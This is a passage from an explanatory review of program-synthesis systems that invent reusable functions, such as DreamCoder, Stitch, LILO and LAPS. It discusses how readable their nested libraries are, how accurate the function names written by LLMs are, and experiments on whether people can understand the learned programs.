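Someone writing the hexagon by hand would probably leave out the scaling by 1. A purely textual method then finds only an unscaled polygon, and the sample programs and their library together take up 81 units of code. babble uses the equation for scaling to find the scaled polygon, which reduces the total to 72. The equation, which a person supplied, leads to a more useful concept, but readers will come across hexagons "scaled by 1".

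The original dataset included these redundant scalings. Cao and colleagues suspect that its creators generated the programs from their own functions, such as "scaled polygon". If so, a tool that finds the scaled polygon in this data is partly recovering a human design, and its success is weaker evidence that it would work in subjects where nobody has organized the code beforehand. But babble doesn't depend on the redundant scalings. When the researchers removed them from the full collection of nuts and bolts, babble with equations compressed the collection to exactly the same size as before.

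Because babble always chooses the most specific pattern, it builds constants into its functions, much as Stitch does. One function draws a ring of circles and takes only the number of circles as an input. Its definition fixes the size of each circle at 0.25 and shifts it by 0.53033 along both axes, which puts it 0.75 from the centre, a figure the reader has to work out. Another function draws a ring of any shape, which is closer to the general idea. Whether a library contains the specific function or the more general one depends on how much the examples varied.

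The researchers named these functions and their inputs themselves for the paper, because babble doesn't choose descriptive names. They argue that the functions match human intuition, which is easy to accept for polygons and rings. They leave the question of readability to future user studies.

### Leroy and the move to Python

Most working programmers would rather read Python than lambda calculus, so *Leroy* (Bellur, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2024) extends Stitch to a subset of Python. It translates Python programs into Stitch's notation, collects Stitch's suggestions and translates the usable ones back into Python.

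Leroy rejects many of Stitch's suggestions when translating them back into Python. Some aren't valid Python, such as a function that takes `==` as an input. Many others are tiny functions that only add two numbers, so Leroy discards anything below a minimum size. On 122 short test programs from a university compiler course, it rejected about 42,000 candidates for being too small and more than 3,000 for being incomplete pieces of code.

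The six remaining functions made the programs 4% more compact, but total code, including the library, grew by 1.2%. By the rule above, the library as a whole wasn't worth adding. Some of the growth came from extra inputs and return values that Python needs for the functions to work. Bellur and colleagues point out that short, varied programs are a hard case and expect better results on larger collections.

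The functions are readable line by line but rather odd. One of them, `multi_assign`, sets `x` to 1 and `y` to 2, copies two of its inputs into other variables, and returns four values. Its inputs have names like `_param1`, and it is difficult to say what the function is for. Bellur and colleagues tested Leroy only for compression and list readability among the goals that remain untested.

*ReLay* (2026), a system that learns functions for laying out analog circuits, limits its search explicitly to make the functions more readable. It scores functions by how much code they save, but allows only those that have at most eight inputs and are used by at least three programs from three independent design groups. Eight inputs is still a lot for a reader to keep track of. The requirement for separate groups is more promising, because a pattern that several teams arrived at independently is more likely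 to be one designers already recognize.

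## Why invented functions become deeply nested

DreamCoder found its sorting program only after six wake-sleep cycles, because the program depends on a chain of functions that the system had to invent first. It invented `filter`, which keeps the items of a list that pass a test, then a function for the largest item, then one for the nth largest.

A function's nesting depth is the number of layers of invented functions between it and the primitives. Ellis and colleagues describe the nth-largest function as "four layers deep", presumably counting the primitives as the first layer. To check the sorting program, someone has to read every layer.

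### Each round builds on the last

DreamCoder's functions become layered because its abstraction phase extracts recurring code from solutions found in the wake phase. Those solutions already call existing functions, so the extracted code includes those calls, and a new function can start out one layer above the old ones.

The preference for short code reinforces this. For example, here is one way to define the largest item with `filter`:

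`maximum(l) = (car (filter l (λ (x) (nil? (filter l (λ (y) (> y x)))))))`

This keeps the items that have no larger item in the list, then takes the first. It has nine symbols, not counting brackets, λs and their variable lists, as before. Writing out both calls to `filter` in primitives would raise the count to 21, so a system that minimises description length favours keeping the calls.

EC², DreamCoder's predecessor, defined the same concept without `filter`. Ellis and colleagues print its version:

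`f1(l) = (foldr l 0 (λ (x a) (if (> a x) a x)))`

Here `foldr` is the earlier `fold` with its inputs in a different order, `x` is the current item, and `a` is the largest found so far, starting from 0. Most programmers would write something like this. It also has nine symbols, so the two definitions are the same length, although one is built directly from primitives and the other from an earlier invention. Which of them enters a library may depend on what the system has already learned. Any function that later calls the nested version gets the extra layer.

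### What the system gains from depth

Designers can't simply forbid nesting and expect the same results. Ellis and colleagues estimate that the difficulty of a search is roughly proportional to

breadth^length

where breadth is the number of functions worth considering at each point and length is the size of the program. The list experiments started with 20 primitives, and DreamCoder added about 20 functions. If all of them were equally likely at every point, a program of 32 primitive calls would be one of 20³², or about 4 × 10⁴¹. A program of five calls from the larger library would be one of 40⁵, or about 100 million. Doubling the number of choices costs far less than the shorter program saves.

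DreamCoder found the five-call version of the sorting program in under ten minutes. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the expanded version would take more than 10⁷² years.

Across domains, deeper libraries were associated with more solved tasks (r = 0.79, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). Library size mattered less. Each data point is one wake-sleep cycle of one run in one domain. Both depth and success increase during training, so they would be somewhat correlated even if depth contributed nothing. The neural network also improved results at every depth. Depth therefore explains at most part of the success, though the search arithmetic is a good reason to think it does contribute.

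Layers alone don't seem to be enough. They help when they are made of parts that other tasks need. In the 2021 version of the work, Ellis and colleagues also tested variants that stored whole solutions as new functions. Later solutions could call these functions, so the variants could build layers too, but they didn't solve more test problems than DreamCoder in any domain.

Training that makes a library more effective also tends to make it more deeply nested, which is awkward for anyone trying to read its functions.

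### How fast the code grows

Suppose `p` is a primitive with one input, and each new function applies the previous one twice:

- `g1(x) = (p (p x))`
- `g2(x) = (g1 (g1 x))`
- `g3(x) = (g2 (g2 x))`

Every definition has three symbols, so k layers take 3k. But `g1` expands to two calls of `p`, `g2` to four and `g3` to eight, so k layers expand to 2ᵏ calls. Ten layers take 30 symbols to define and expand to 1,024 calls. Twenty layers take 60 symbols and expand to more than a million. If the number of calls to the layer below varies, the general formula is the product

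c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ

where cᵢ is the number of times that layer i calls the one beneath it. A layer that makes only one call doesn't multiply anything.

Expansion can also duplicate a function's inputs. The `maximum` function above uses its list twice, so if the list is the result of some computation, a full expansion contains that computation twice. For example, a function for the nth largest item could use `filter` to keep the items that at least n items equal or exceed, counting the item itself, and then take the maximum of those. It would call `filter` once to select the items and again, inside the test, to count. Expanding `maximum` duplicates both calls and adds two from its own code, so the full expansion has 2 × 2 + 2 = 6 copies of the code for `filter`.

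A reader can either go through the definitions in order, starting from the primitives, or read the expansion. The number of symbols involved differs a lot from case to case:

| Function | Layers | All definitions | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC²'s fourth-degree polynomial | 5 | 22 | 17 |
| `maximum`, using `filter` | 2 | 19 | 21 |
| Doubling chain | 5 | 15 | 33 |
| Doubling chain | 10 | 30 | 1,025 |

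The polynomial is the deepest real function here, but its expansion is shorter than its definitions. Its layers mostly call each other once, so each adds only a few symbols, and the expansion fits on one line of ordinary algebra. Someone reading the five definitions in order has to remember a partial formula from each one to the next. The doubling chain is easier to understand from its definitions. After two or three of them, the reader sees the pattern and knows that `g10` applies `p` 1,024 times, whereas in the expansion they would have to count.

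Depth alone is a poor measure of how hard a function is to read. Replacing function calls with their definitions fails when code repeats, and reading the layers in order fails when the reader slightly misunderstands a lower one. Every layer above it then seems wrong too or, worse, seems right and hides the mistake.

### An easy entry and a hard one

The list functions that EC² learned include this one:

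`f0(l,p) = (foldr l nil (λ (x a) (if (p x) (cons x a) a)))`

It goes through the list and adds each item `x` to the result only if `x` passes the test `p`. This is `filter`, and a programmer would probably define it the same way. A reader who knows `foldr` needs perhaps a minute to understand it.

This one, from the text-editing library, is about the same length:

`f1(s,c) = (foldr s s (λ (x a) (cdr (if (= c x) s a))))`

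Ellis and colleagues explain the function as "Drop characters from s until c reached", but this is hard to see from the code, which reads the text from right to left. Take the text "Jo Li", with a space as the character `c`. The function begins with the whole text. At "i" it removes the first character, leaving "o Li", and at "L" it removes another, leaving " Li". At the space, it goes back to the whole text and removes one character, which gives "o Li" again. At "o" and "J" it removes two more, leaving "Li".

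The function works because the last reset always happens at the first space in the text. After that, it removes as many characters as come before the space, plus the space itself. I doubt many people would think to write it this way.

The explanation is also slightly off, since the function removes the space too. That matters one layer up, where another function uses `f1` to abbreviate names:

`f2(s) = (unfold s is-nil car (λ (z) (f1 z " ")))`

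`unfold` builds a list by repeating a step. In `f2`, it outputs the first character, uses `f1` to jump to the next word, and stops when no text is left, so "Jo Li" becomes "JL". If `f1` stopped in front of the space, as its description suggests, `f2` would output "J" and then spaces forever. A reader who trusts the description will conclude that `f2` is broken, or will not notice that the description is inconsistent with `f2`.

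EC²'s function for checking whether a list contains k has a similar trap:

`f2(l,k) = (foldr l (is-nil l) (λ (x a) (if a a (= k x))))`

The search should start from "false", but the primitives include no constant for it, so `(is-nil l)`, which tests whether the list is empty, presumably stands in. When the list is empty, this test is true, so the function returns true for any k, even though an empty list contains nothing. This error matters more in a library than in a single program, because every function that calls this one on an empty list gets a wrong answer from code that the reader may have accepted as correct several layers earlier.

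Numbered names make such mistakes easy to miss, even for the people who built the system. In a 2018 workshop paper, Ellis and colleagues print a function labelled "rational function" as `f6(x) = (f5 (f0 x))`. Since `f5` divides a number by its input and `f0` adds a number, this correctly gives r₁/(x + r₂). The conference paper from the same year has `f6(x) = (f4 (f0 x))` under the same label, but `f4` is the fourth-degree polynomial, so this version contains no division. It is almost certainly a misprint, and someone would probably have caught it if the functions had descriptive names.

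### Depth that trained readers hardly notice

Some deep libraries are easy to read because the reader learned the lower layers at school. In the physics experiment, DreamCoder started with arithmetic and general list functions such as `map` and `fold`, and first built up vector algebra, with vectors as lists of numbers. Chaudhuri prints one of the results, the dot product, in two forms:

`(sum-components (zip v u (λ (a b) (* b a))))`

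`(fold (zip v u (λ (a b) (* b a))) 0 (λ (x y) (+ x y)))`

`zip` goes through two lists together and combines each pair of items, here by multiplying them. For `[1 2 3]` and `[4 5 6]` it gives `[4 10 18]`, which adds up to 32. The first form follows the textbook definition, which multiplies matching components and adds the results. The second replaces `sum-components` with its definition, so the reader has to recognize that the `fold` is a sum. The second form has 11 symbols, while the first has 13 including the definition of `sum-components`, but readers who have taken a physics course will prefer the first.

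Further up, the library has a general inverse-square law, which DreamCoder used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. One entry, labelled `ab/|v|²`, multiplies two quantities and divides by the square of a distance. The gravitational constant doesn't appear because the experiment used Planck units, in which it equals 1. Without it, the two laws have the same form. The library also has entries labelled `2a/b` and `ab-cd`. These are easy to calculate, but their labels only repeat the formulas, so a reader would have to look at the programs that call these entries to learn what they are for.

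Functional programmers have a similar advantage with the library that DreamCoder built from a few primitives from 1959 Lisp. DreamCoder invented `fold` first, then `unfold`, and then defined all the other recursive functions through these two. `map` and `filter` are variations on `fold`, while `index`, which picks out an item by its position, combines the `fold` and `unfold` families. Programmers already knew this way of organizing code as "origami programming". DreamCoder produced these layers without its neural network, using only abstraction and search.

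The number of layers can be a poor guide to how easy a function is to read. The version of `map` built step by step earlier uses recursion directly, while the origami library defines `map` using `fold`, which adds a layer. Many programmers would still find the second version easier because they already know `fold` and don't need to read its definition. A beginner would also have to work through the recursion in `fold`.

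### Ways to keep libraries flatter

DreamCoder's score has no penalty for depth. It would be simple to subtract a fixed amount for every layer beneath every function, but harder to choose the amount. Written out entirely in primitives, the first three functions of the doubling chain take 17 symbols instead of 9. That adds eight symbols to remove three layers in total, so the flat version scores better if the penalty is more than about 2.7 symbols per layer. For ten functions, the flat definitions take 2,056 symbols instead of 30 and remove 45 layers, so the penalty would have to be more than 45 symbols per layer. A penalty that large would also make the system flatten `maximum`, where the call to `filter` does no harm.

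Flattening definitions in this way doesn't lengthen the programs that call them, so it need not slow the search. It does lengthen the library and make it harder to see how the functions are related, because the reader sees the code for `filter` six times and has to notice that it is the same code. A strict limit on depth does more damage to the system. If the nth-largest function is too deep to store, its code has to go into the sorting program, which becomes longer and much harder to find.

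Another approach is to discard the library after each round, expand every solution into primitives and compress them all again. This removes early inventions that no longer help compression, along with the layers they added. But the compressor then has to process longer programs, such as a sorting program with 32 calls instead of five. This is more practical with a fast tool like Stitch than with DreamCoder's own refactoring. Even with Stitch, the new library won't necessarily be flat, because Stitch adds functions one at a time and can build several layers in one round. The labels may also change, and a reader who had worked out what `f12` does would then have to work it out again.

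Designers can also start the system with higher-level functions. Ellis and colleagues calculate that rediscovering origami programming took about a year of total processor time, and suggest that future systems might begin with something like the standard library of a modern programming language. If `filter` and `maximum` are supplied, the system needs two fewer inventions to reach sorting, and the supplied functions come with names and documentation. However, the search then has more functions to choose from at every step, and someone has to know in advance which ones the subject needs.

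## Giving invented functions names and descriptions

Stitch only numbers the functions it finds, so a reader who comes across `fn_42` has to look up its definition. LILO adds a step called AutoDoc, in which an LLM writes a name and a short description for each new function. (Software that decompiles machine code faces a similar problem, because compilers usually discard the original names.)

Grand and colleagues wanted the names to help people and, more immediately, the LLM that writes many of LILO's programs. An LLM, like a human programmer, relies on function names.

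### From `fn_42` to `vowel_regex`

In each round, LILO solves tasks and passes the solutions to Stitch, which extracts up to ten functions. AutoDoc then goes through these one at a time:

1. It shows the LLM the library, including the names and descriptions written so far.
2. It adds the next function's definition and type signature, which lists the kinds of input the function takes and the kind of output it returns.
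3. It adds up to ten solved tasks that use the function, each with an English description and a program.
4. It asks for a unique name and a description. If the LLM can't think of a good name, it may answer `null`.

One usage example for `fn_42`, the vowel expression, has the description "if there is vowel replace that with s" and the program `(λ (fn_43 $0 's' fn_42))`. The LLM named the function `vowel_regex`, where "regex" is short for "regular expression".

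Later prompts use the new name. When the LLM gets to `fn_51`, the definition contains `(not vowel_regex)` instead of `(not fn_42)`, which makes it easier to tell that the function deals with consonants. The LLM named it `replace_consonant_with_substring`.

The first name was much easier for the LLM to find because the task descriptions already contained the word "vowel". In the main experiments, these descriptions came from templates and corresponded closely to the correct programs. AutoDoc was therefore partly reusing vocabulary that people had supplied, and naming functions would be harder in a subject where tasks have no descriptions.

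The names can also change, because LILO rebuilds its library and documents it again in every round. In a sample prompt from the same paper, the vowel expression is called `vowel_or`.

### Whether the names helped the LLM

Grand and colleagues tested LILO on editing text, answering questions about scenes of simple objects, and drawing with a simulated pen. They ran each version of the system three times per domain. OpenAI's Codex model wrote the programs and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the names. The table gives the average percentage of test tasks solved by the LLM alone, without conventional program search.

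| Domain | LLM alone | LLM with unnamed functions | LLM with named functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editing | 76.1 | 53.2 | 62.9 |
| Scenes | 88.7 | 85.8 | 88.0 |
| Drawing | 32.1 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

According to the paper, adding unnamed functions changed the results by −30.60, −2.91 and −11.11 percentage points. The first figure, for text editing, compares the best runs; the average change there was −22.93 points. The other two figures compare averages. Adding names then changed the averages by +9.73, +2.27 and 0.00 points.

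A library can do harm even though it makes programs shorter. The LLM learned the language from example programs in its prompt, which Stitch had rewritten to use labels like `fn_43`. Grand and colleagues suspect that these labels obfuscated the examples. A conventional search doesn't have this problem because it ignores function names.

In text editing, adding names recovered less than half of the loss. The benefit of names is fairly clear only in this domain, because results in the other two varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 8 to 21 points for the versions with a library. Even with names, the LLM solved fewer tasks with the library than without it in all three domains.

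The complete system, which adds conventional search, did better. It solved 77%, 97% and 49% of the tasks, compared with 77%, 96% and 38% for an LLM with search but no library. The researchers did not test the complete system without names, so it is unclear how much the names contributed.

### Names and newer models

These results come from models available in 2023. Later studies have mostly tested how well LLMs understand existing code, a different task that depends on names in a similar way.

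In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in Python classes and asked four LLMs to summarize the code. GPT-4o graded the summaries out of 100. Its own score fell from 87.3 to 58.7, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o recognized one program as a game of Minesweeper when it had its original names, but without them it described the code line by line and never mentioned the game. Replacing names made much less difference for solutions to programming contests, where most variables already have one- or two-letter names and the algorithm is often familiar.

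Predicting a program's output shouldn't depend on the names in it. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested this by replacing the names in short Python functions with common but irrelevant ones. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.4%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 99.2% to 75.8%. However, GPT-5.2's accuracy also dropped to about 76% when the researchers changed the syntax, and again when they changed only the prompt. The loss of meaningful names may therefore not have caused GPT-5.2's difficulty.

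Gemini's result suggests that a strong model can trace a short function without useful names. It doesn't show that the model could identify the function's purpose, or trace several layers of unnamed functions equally well. *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for finding C and C++ code, reports that when descriptive names are missing, search models need the definitions of helper functions to infer what the main function does. In a deep library, those helpers call other helpers, so the models would need those definitions too.

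Names may also help partly because familiar ones let a model recall code it has seen before. When Le, Pham and their co-authors changed the inputs to contest problems, GPT-4o gave the answer for the original input 13 times, but only twice when the names were misleading. Recall would not help with a function that a system has just invented.

### Unhelpful names and false ones

LILO's drawing library has a function that draws a regular polygon. Its usage examples include "a small square" and "a small 7 gon", but the LLM named it `turtle_loop_move_rotate`. The name accurately describes how the function moves the turtle (the simulated pen), but a reader still has to work out that moving and turning in a loop draws a polygon.

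The description of a related function, `double_length_loop_move_rotate`, has a more serious problem. The code doubles the standard length once and uses the result for every side, so each side of a pentagon has length 2. According to the description, the distance doubles on each pass through the loop, which would give sides of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and make a spiral.

Grand and colleagues attribute errors like this to the sequential prompts, in which the LLM may repeat a statement that was true of an earlier function. For example, two snowflake functions have identical descriptions, but one is called `turtle_snowflake_with_arms` and the other `snowflake_with_rotating_arms`, as if the arms rotated in only one of them. The actual difference is that the first draws its arms twice as large.

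The text-editing library contains a more widespread mistake. In regular expressions, a dot stands for any character, and LILO's programs use it to split a word into letters. The LLM misread the dot as a period, and six of the ten descriptions refer to text "separated by periods".

It also gave the name `replace_first_occurrence` to this function:

`(λ (λ (λ (flatten (cons $0 (cons $1 (cdr (split '.' $2))))))))`

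According to its description, the function finds one piece of text inside another and replaces it, but the code removes the first letter of a word and puts the other two inputs in front of what is left. Given "cat", "b" and "q", in that order, it returns "qbat". A function that matched the description would return "cat", because "cat" has no "b" to replace with "q".

Two functions in the scene library, `filter_by_color` and `filter_objects_by_color`, also share a description, according to which they return the objects with a specified colour. The first does this. The second overwrites objects of the wrong colour with other objects from the list, which works if at least one object has the right colour. If none does, the code as printed returns an object of the wrong colour, whereas `filter_by_color` returns an empty list.

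### Why a wrong name can be worse than a number

A label like `fn_44` at least prompts a reader to look at the definition. An incorrect name like `replace_first_occurrence` makes that seem unnecessary, and it looks as trustworthy as `vowel_regex`, which is correct. The models that Grand and colleagues used for naming could answer `null` but never did, so readers had no warning of which names were wrong.

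There is experimental evidence that wrong names mislead LLMs. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) put names from one function into an unrelated one. They then showed LLMs the altered code with descriptions of both functions and asked which description was right.

| Model | Original names | Numbered placeholders | Names from another function |
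|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

GPT-4o-mini did as well with placeholders as with the original names, so it could evidently get the answer from the code. The borrowed names led it to the wrong answer in almost a quarter of cases. GPT-3.5-turbo, a later version of the model that named LILO's functions, did little better than guessing.

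Wrong names don't always have this effect. When Shen and colleagues asked for a variable's type and the surrounding code made the answer clear, changing the variable's name made little difference. Results for predicting a program's output are mixed. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), Le, Nguyen and Nguyen tested small open models, and the most accurate got 64% right with meaningless names and 52% with misleading ones. But in the 2025 study of contest solutions, GPT-4o got 82% right with misleading names and 76% with numbered placeholders.

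People can also form a false first impression from misleading cues in code, though they may check it against the definition if they have a reason to. This matters for the objection that symbolic programs look understandable only because of their labels. A reader who relies mainly on a label can understand the function only as well as the label describes it.

### Checking a description by running the function

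Grand and colleagues suggest that future systems could verify their documentation. Since the functions are executable, a system could do part of this automatically. It could generate inputs that fit the type signature, then ask a second LLM to predict the outputs from the name and description, without seeing the code. The system would compare these predictions with what the function returns. For `replace_first_occurrence`, the single test above would be enough to reveal the mismatch, because "cat" and "qbat" differ. For the drawing function, the system could record the length of each side.

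The two colour filters select the same objects whenever the requested colour is present, so to tell them apart, a test would have to request a colour that is absent. AutoDoc's usage examples are unlikely to reveal such differences because they come only from programs that solved their tasks. Empty lists, missing items and repeated items would be sensible inputs to add.

Examples from the LLM that wrote the function are a weaker check, because they can run without errors and still rest on the same false assumption as the function. *From Abstraction to Action* (2026) describes an experiment in which LLMs wrote their own libraries, with descriptions and executable examples. One library wrongly treated a board as a rectangular grid, and the LLM did worse with it than with no library.

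Comparing outputs also wouldn't catch a name like `turtle_loop_move_rotate`, because the name is accurate. A different test could show a second LLM the names of several functions and ask which one draws a square. If it often chose the wrong function, the name would need improving. The test would measure how well the names work for an LLM, though, and a person might find them harder or easier to understand.

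### Using language to choose the functions

AutoDoc can only name functions that Stitch has already found, and a name doesn't make a function like `fn0`, which adds three to a product, any more natural. An earlier system, LAPS, uses language while choosing the functions. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (Wong, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) introduced LAPS as an extension of DreamCoder.

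Their main example is also about polygons. If the solved tasks happen to involve polygons with sides of length 3, compression may favour a function that takes the number of sides and fixes the length at 3. A programmer would probably make the length an input too. The more general function may save less code, but it corresponds better to the word "gon" in descriptions such as "large six gon" and "small nine gon".

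LAPS makes this correspondence part of the score. It learns a simple translation model, which estimates the probability of a description from the functions in a program:

P(description | program) ∝ ∏ P(w | l)

Here w is a word in the description, l is a function in the program, and the product runs over all pairs of w and l. Suppose a program draws a polygon using only primitives for loops, movement and division. None of these primitives predicts "gon" well, because they also occur in programs for other shapes. A polygon function predicts the word much better. LAPS therefore scores libraries higher when their functions match individual words, while still taking description length into account.

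Language also guides the search for programs, and this seems to account for much of the improvement. DreamCoder without language solved 42.6% of drawing tasks on average. Using descriptions in the search raised this to 52.9%, and adding the assumption that unfamiliar words probably refer to less-used functions raised it to 80.2%. When LAPS also used language to choose functions, it solved 82.0%. Using language to choose functions lowered the text-editing result from 57.0% to 54.6%. In the scene domain, its effect ranged from a loss of about one point to a gain of nearly 14, depending on the training setup.

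The libraries themselves did improve. Wong and colleagues ran a plain search without descriptions, using the best library from each system. The search solved 62% of the drawing tasks with LAPS's library and 41% with DreamCoder's. But LAPS had also solved more tasks during training, so it had more programs to extract functions from. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from matching functions to words.

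LAPS can make the structure of a library easier to read by changing what becomes a function, while AutoDoc can make the names easier to understand. LAPS learns which words go with each function but doesn't write an explanation. AutoDoc also has some indirect influence on structure, because the LLM uses the names when it writes the programs that Stitch compresses in the next round. A system could use both methods.

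LAPS depends on descriptions that use words consistently, and template descriptions are more consistent than human ones. When trained and tested on human descriptions, its best run solved 59% of the drawing tasks, compared with 98% for template descriptions. The human descriptions vary widely. Grand and colleagues mention a drawing that one person described as a three-sided snowflake, with details about its arms, and another called just "boomerang".

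Neither paper tested whether people could read the resulting libraries. Online workers hired through Mechanical Turk wrote descriptions of tasks, but neither team asked anyone to explain a learned function, predict its output or change it. The evidence that LILO's names make its libraries more readable comes only from the researchers' own inspection and the LLM's results, which did not improve on the drawing tasks.

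## What experiments with human readers have found

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed judging learning systems partly by what they do for people. In his terms, a weak learner improves at its task as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner also teaches it to people, who then perform better than they could by studying the data alone.

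DreamCoder and LILO are strong learners by Michie's criteria, but nobody has shown that they meet his highest standard, ultra-strong learning. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that standard as a central objective for AI systems that do science, because it "turns explanation into an empirical question".

### When an invented predicate helped

The first tests came from inductive logic programming, a field in which systems learn logical rules from examples. In Prolog, the language used in these tests, a rule looks like this:

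`p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).`

It means that `p` holds between X and Y if `p1` holds between X and some Z, and also between Z and Y. `p` and `p1` are predicates, the counterpart of functions in DreamCoder. Two more rules define `p1`:

- `p1(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).`
- `p1(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).`

`p1` means "parent" and `p` means "grandparent". A system that starts with only `father` and `mother` can invent `p1`. Without `p1`, it needs four rules to define "grandparent", one for each combination of father and mother.

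Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, tested whether invented predicates help readers. They defined comprehensibility as how accurately, on average, people can apply a program to new cases after studying it briefly. In April 2016, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a Prolog course worked through definitions of four family relations, two with an invented predicate, `p1`, and two without. They answered seven questions about each definition, such as whether `p(bill,bob)` is true, and tried to say what `p` meant. Some students saw `father` and `mother` in the rules, while others saw `q1` and `q2` instead.

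The table counts every predicate and variable as one symbol, which is how the researchers define a program's size.

| Relation | Symbols without `p1` | Symbols with `p1` | Students who named `p` correctly | Their average score (of 7) | Average score with a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
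| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

The invented predicate did not help in general. The only sign of a benefit was for "great-grandparent", where `p1` cuts the definition to a quarter of its length, and only among students who saw `q1` and `q2` and had to answer the questions before thinking about a name. These students got about 1.6 more questions right with `p1`, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09).

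An invention may therefore have to save a lot of reading before people notice any benefit. Length isn't the only thing that matters, though. Students did worst on "ancestor", whose definition is short but refers to itself. They also saw it last, so some of them may have done badly because they were tired.

Familiar names for the two basic relations helped more consistently. Average scores for all four relations were higher with `father` and `mother`, although the difference was clearly significant only for "grandfather". `p1` never had a meaningful name, so the experiment didn't test whether the label "parent" would have made the invention more useful. LILO's AutoDoc is meant to provide this kind of label.

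Students who worked out what `p` meant answered more questions correctly, but students who had to name it before answering did no better overall. A correct name may mostly be a sign that the reader has already understood. The wrong names were often too narrow, such as "grandfather" for "grandparent", or too broad, such as "related" for "ancestor".

Expertise also mattered. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students who knew Prolog well, 13 answered everything correctly, whichever version they saw. Every participant in both groups already knew what a parent is. Schmid and colleagues left unfamiliar concepts, which are the harder case for a learned library, for later work.

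### Rules that people could use but not find

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, disguised the "grandparent" relation as a chemical reaction between made-up substances. The 43 participants, again students with a background in Prolog, had to work out which pairs of substances react in this way.

Twenty-two of the students first tried to find the rule from examples. The researchers left the one student who succeeded out of the comparison. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven. After reading the rules that a learning system called Metagol had found from the same examples, they averaged 5.24. A separate group of 21 students, who saw Metagol's rules from the start, averaged 4.33.

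The first score is suspiciously low. Five of the questions have two possible answers and two have four, so someone who guessed every time would get about three right. Students could also answer "don't know", and presumably many did. Some of the later improvement may therefore come from students being more willing to answer, although 5.24 is still well above what guessing would produce.

Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. It is good evidence that people can apply a learned definition they could not have found themselves. It is weaker evidence about inventions, because the definition had four rules, as many as "grandparent" needs without `p1`.

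### Explanations that made players worse

A learned program can also leave people worse off. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measured a program's explanatory effect as

E = C(with explanation) − C(without explanation)

where C is people's average accuracy on new cases. A negative E means that people would have done better with the examples alone.

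Ai and colleagues taught people strategies for noughts and crosses that a system called MIPlain had learned. In three trials with the ordinary game, they found no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already play it well. They then disguised it as the Island Game, in which players claim territories and win by holding three on one island or three with the same resource. The two games have the same structure, but few people recognize this.

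MIPlain's strategy uses the idea of a pair, which is two marks in a line whose third place is free. Its rules for the first player amount to this:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent's reply you have no pairs but can win in two.

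The researchers turned these rules into short texts and pictures. They recruited 90 people online and compared 58 whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low. Half of the 58 saw practice positions with the correct answers, and the other half also saw the explanations.

The explanations made no clear difference to how well people played positions they could win in one move. On positions that took two moves to win, the group given explanations did better afterwards than the group without them (p = 0.028). On positions that took three, people who had read the explanations did worse than before (p = 0.005). A second trial compared only nine students, too few to confirm either effect.

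Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window". A learned program helps only if it is small enough to learn and if applying it takes less mental effort than solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in one move fails the second condition, since it saves no work. To measure whether a program is small enough to learn, they count how many programs of that size a learner might have to consider:

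mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

Here n is the number of rules, m is the number of rule templates, p is the number of predicates, and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. For this game m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, which gives 32ⁿ possibilities. The researchers set the limit at two rules for the online participants and four for the students, based on how much of the strategy people could put into words. Two rules give about a thousand possibilities and four give about a million. The three-move strategy takes seven rules to write out, which gives 34 billion.

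The formula fits the results, but the researchers set the limits using answers from the same experiments, so the fit is not an independent test. The idea behind the formula is plausible and older than the experiments. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) recounts Michie's belief that people can understand only programs with the right balance between what they must remember and what they must calculate.

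The three-move rule calls the two-move rule, so it is the closest these experiments come to testing nested functions. The drop in scores may mean that deep libraries are hard to understand, or it may only reflect that winning in three moves is harder than winning in two, however it is explained. A fairer test would give people the same strategy written with and without nested functions.

The concept of a pair probably accounts for much of the benefit. An earlier system, MIGO, learned to play without it, and its rule for winning in two moves requires the player to consider every possible reply. A player who uses pairs only has to count them. However, MIPlain's designers supplied the concept, and the researchers did not test MIGO's rules on people. Ai and colleagues suggest that future systems might invent such concepts themselves.

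### Nesting and names in ordinary code

Many more experiments have studied code written by people. Lubo Argumedo (2019), in *Influencia del uso de recomendaciones de legibilidad en la facilidad de comprensión de software*, reports an online experiment with 275 participants and 32 short pieces of Java, some with errors. Programmers are often advised not to put loops and conditions inside one another. When code followed this advice, participants read it faster, felt more confident that they had understood it, and seemed better at finding errors. Following another common piece of advice, to avoid do-while loops, made no significant difference to anything the study measured.

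The result on nesting does not apply directly to learned libraries, because the nested parts of the Java code are all visible on the page, while each layer of a library is behind a function call. Moving an inner loop into its own function reduces the visible nesting but adds a layer of function calls. The Java experiment might even count in favour of layers, as long as the reader knows what each function does.

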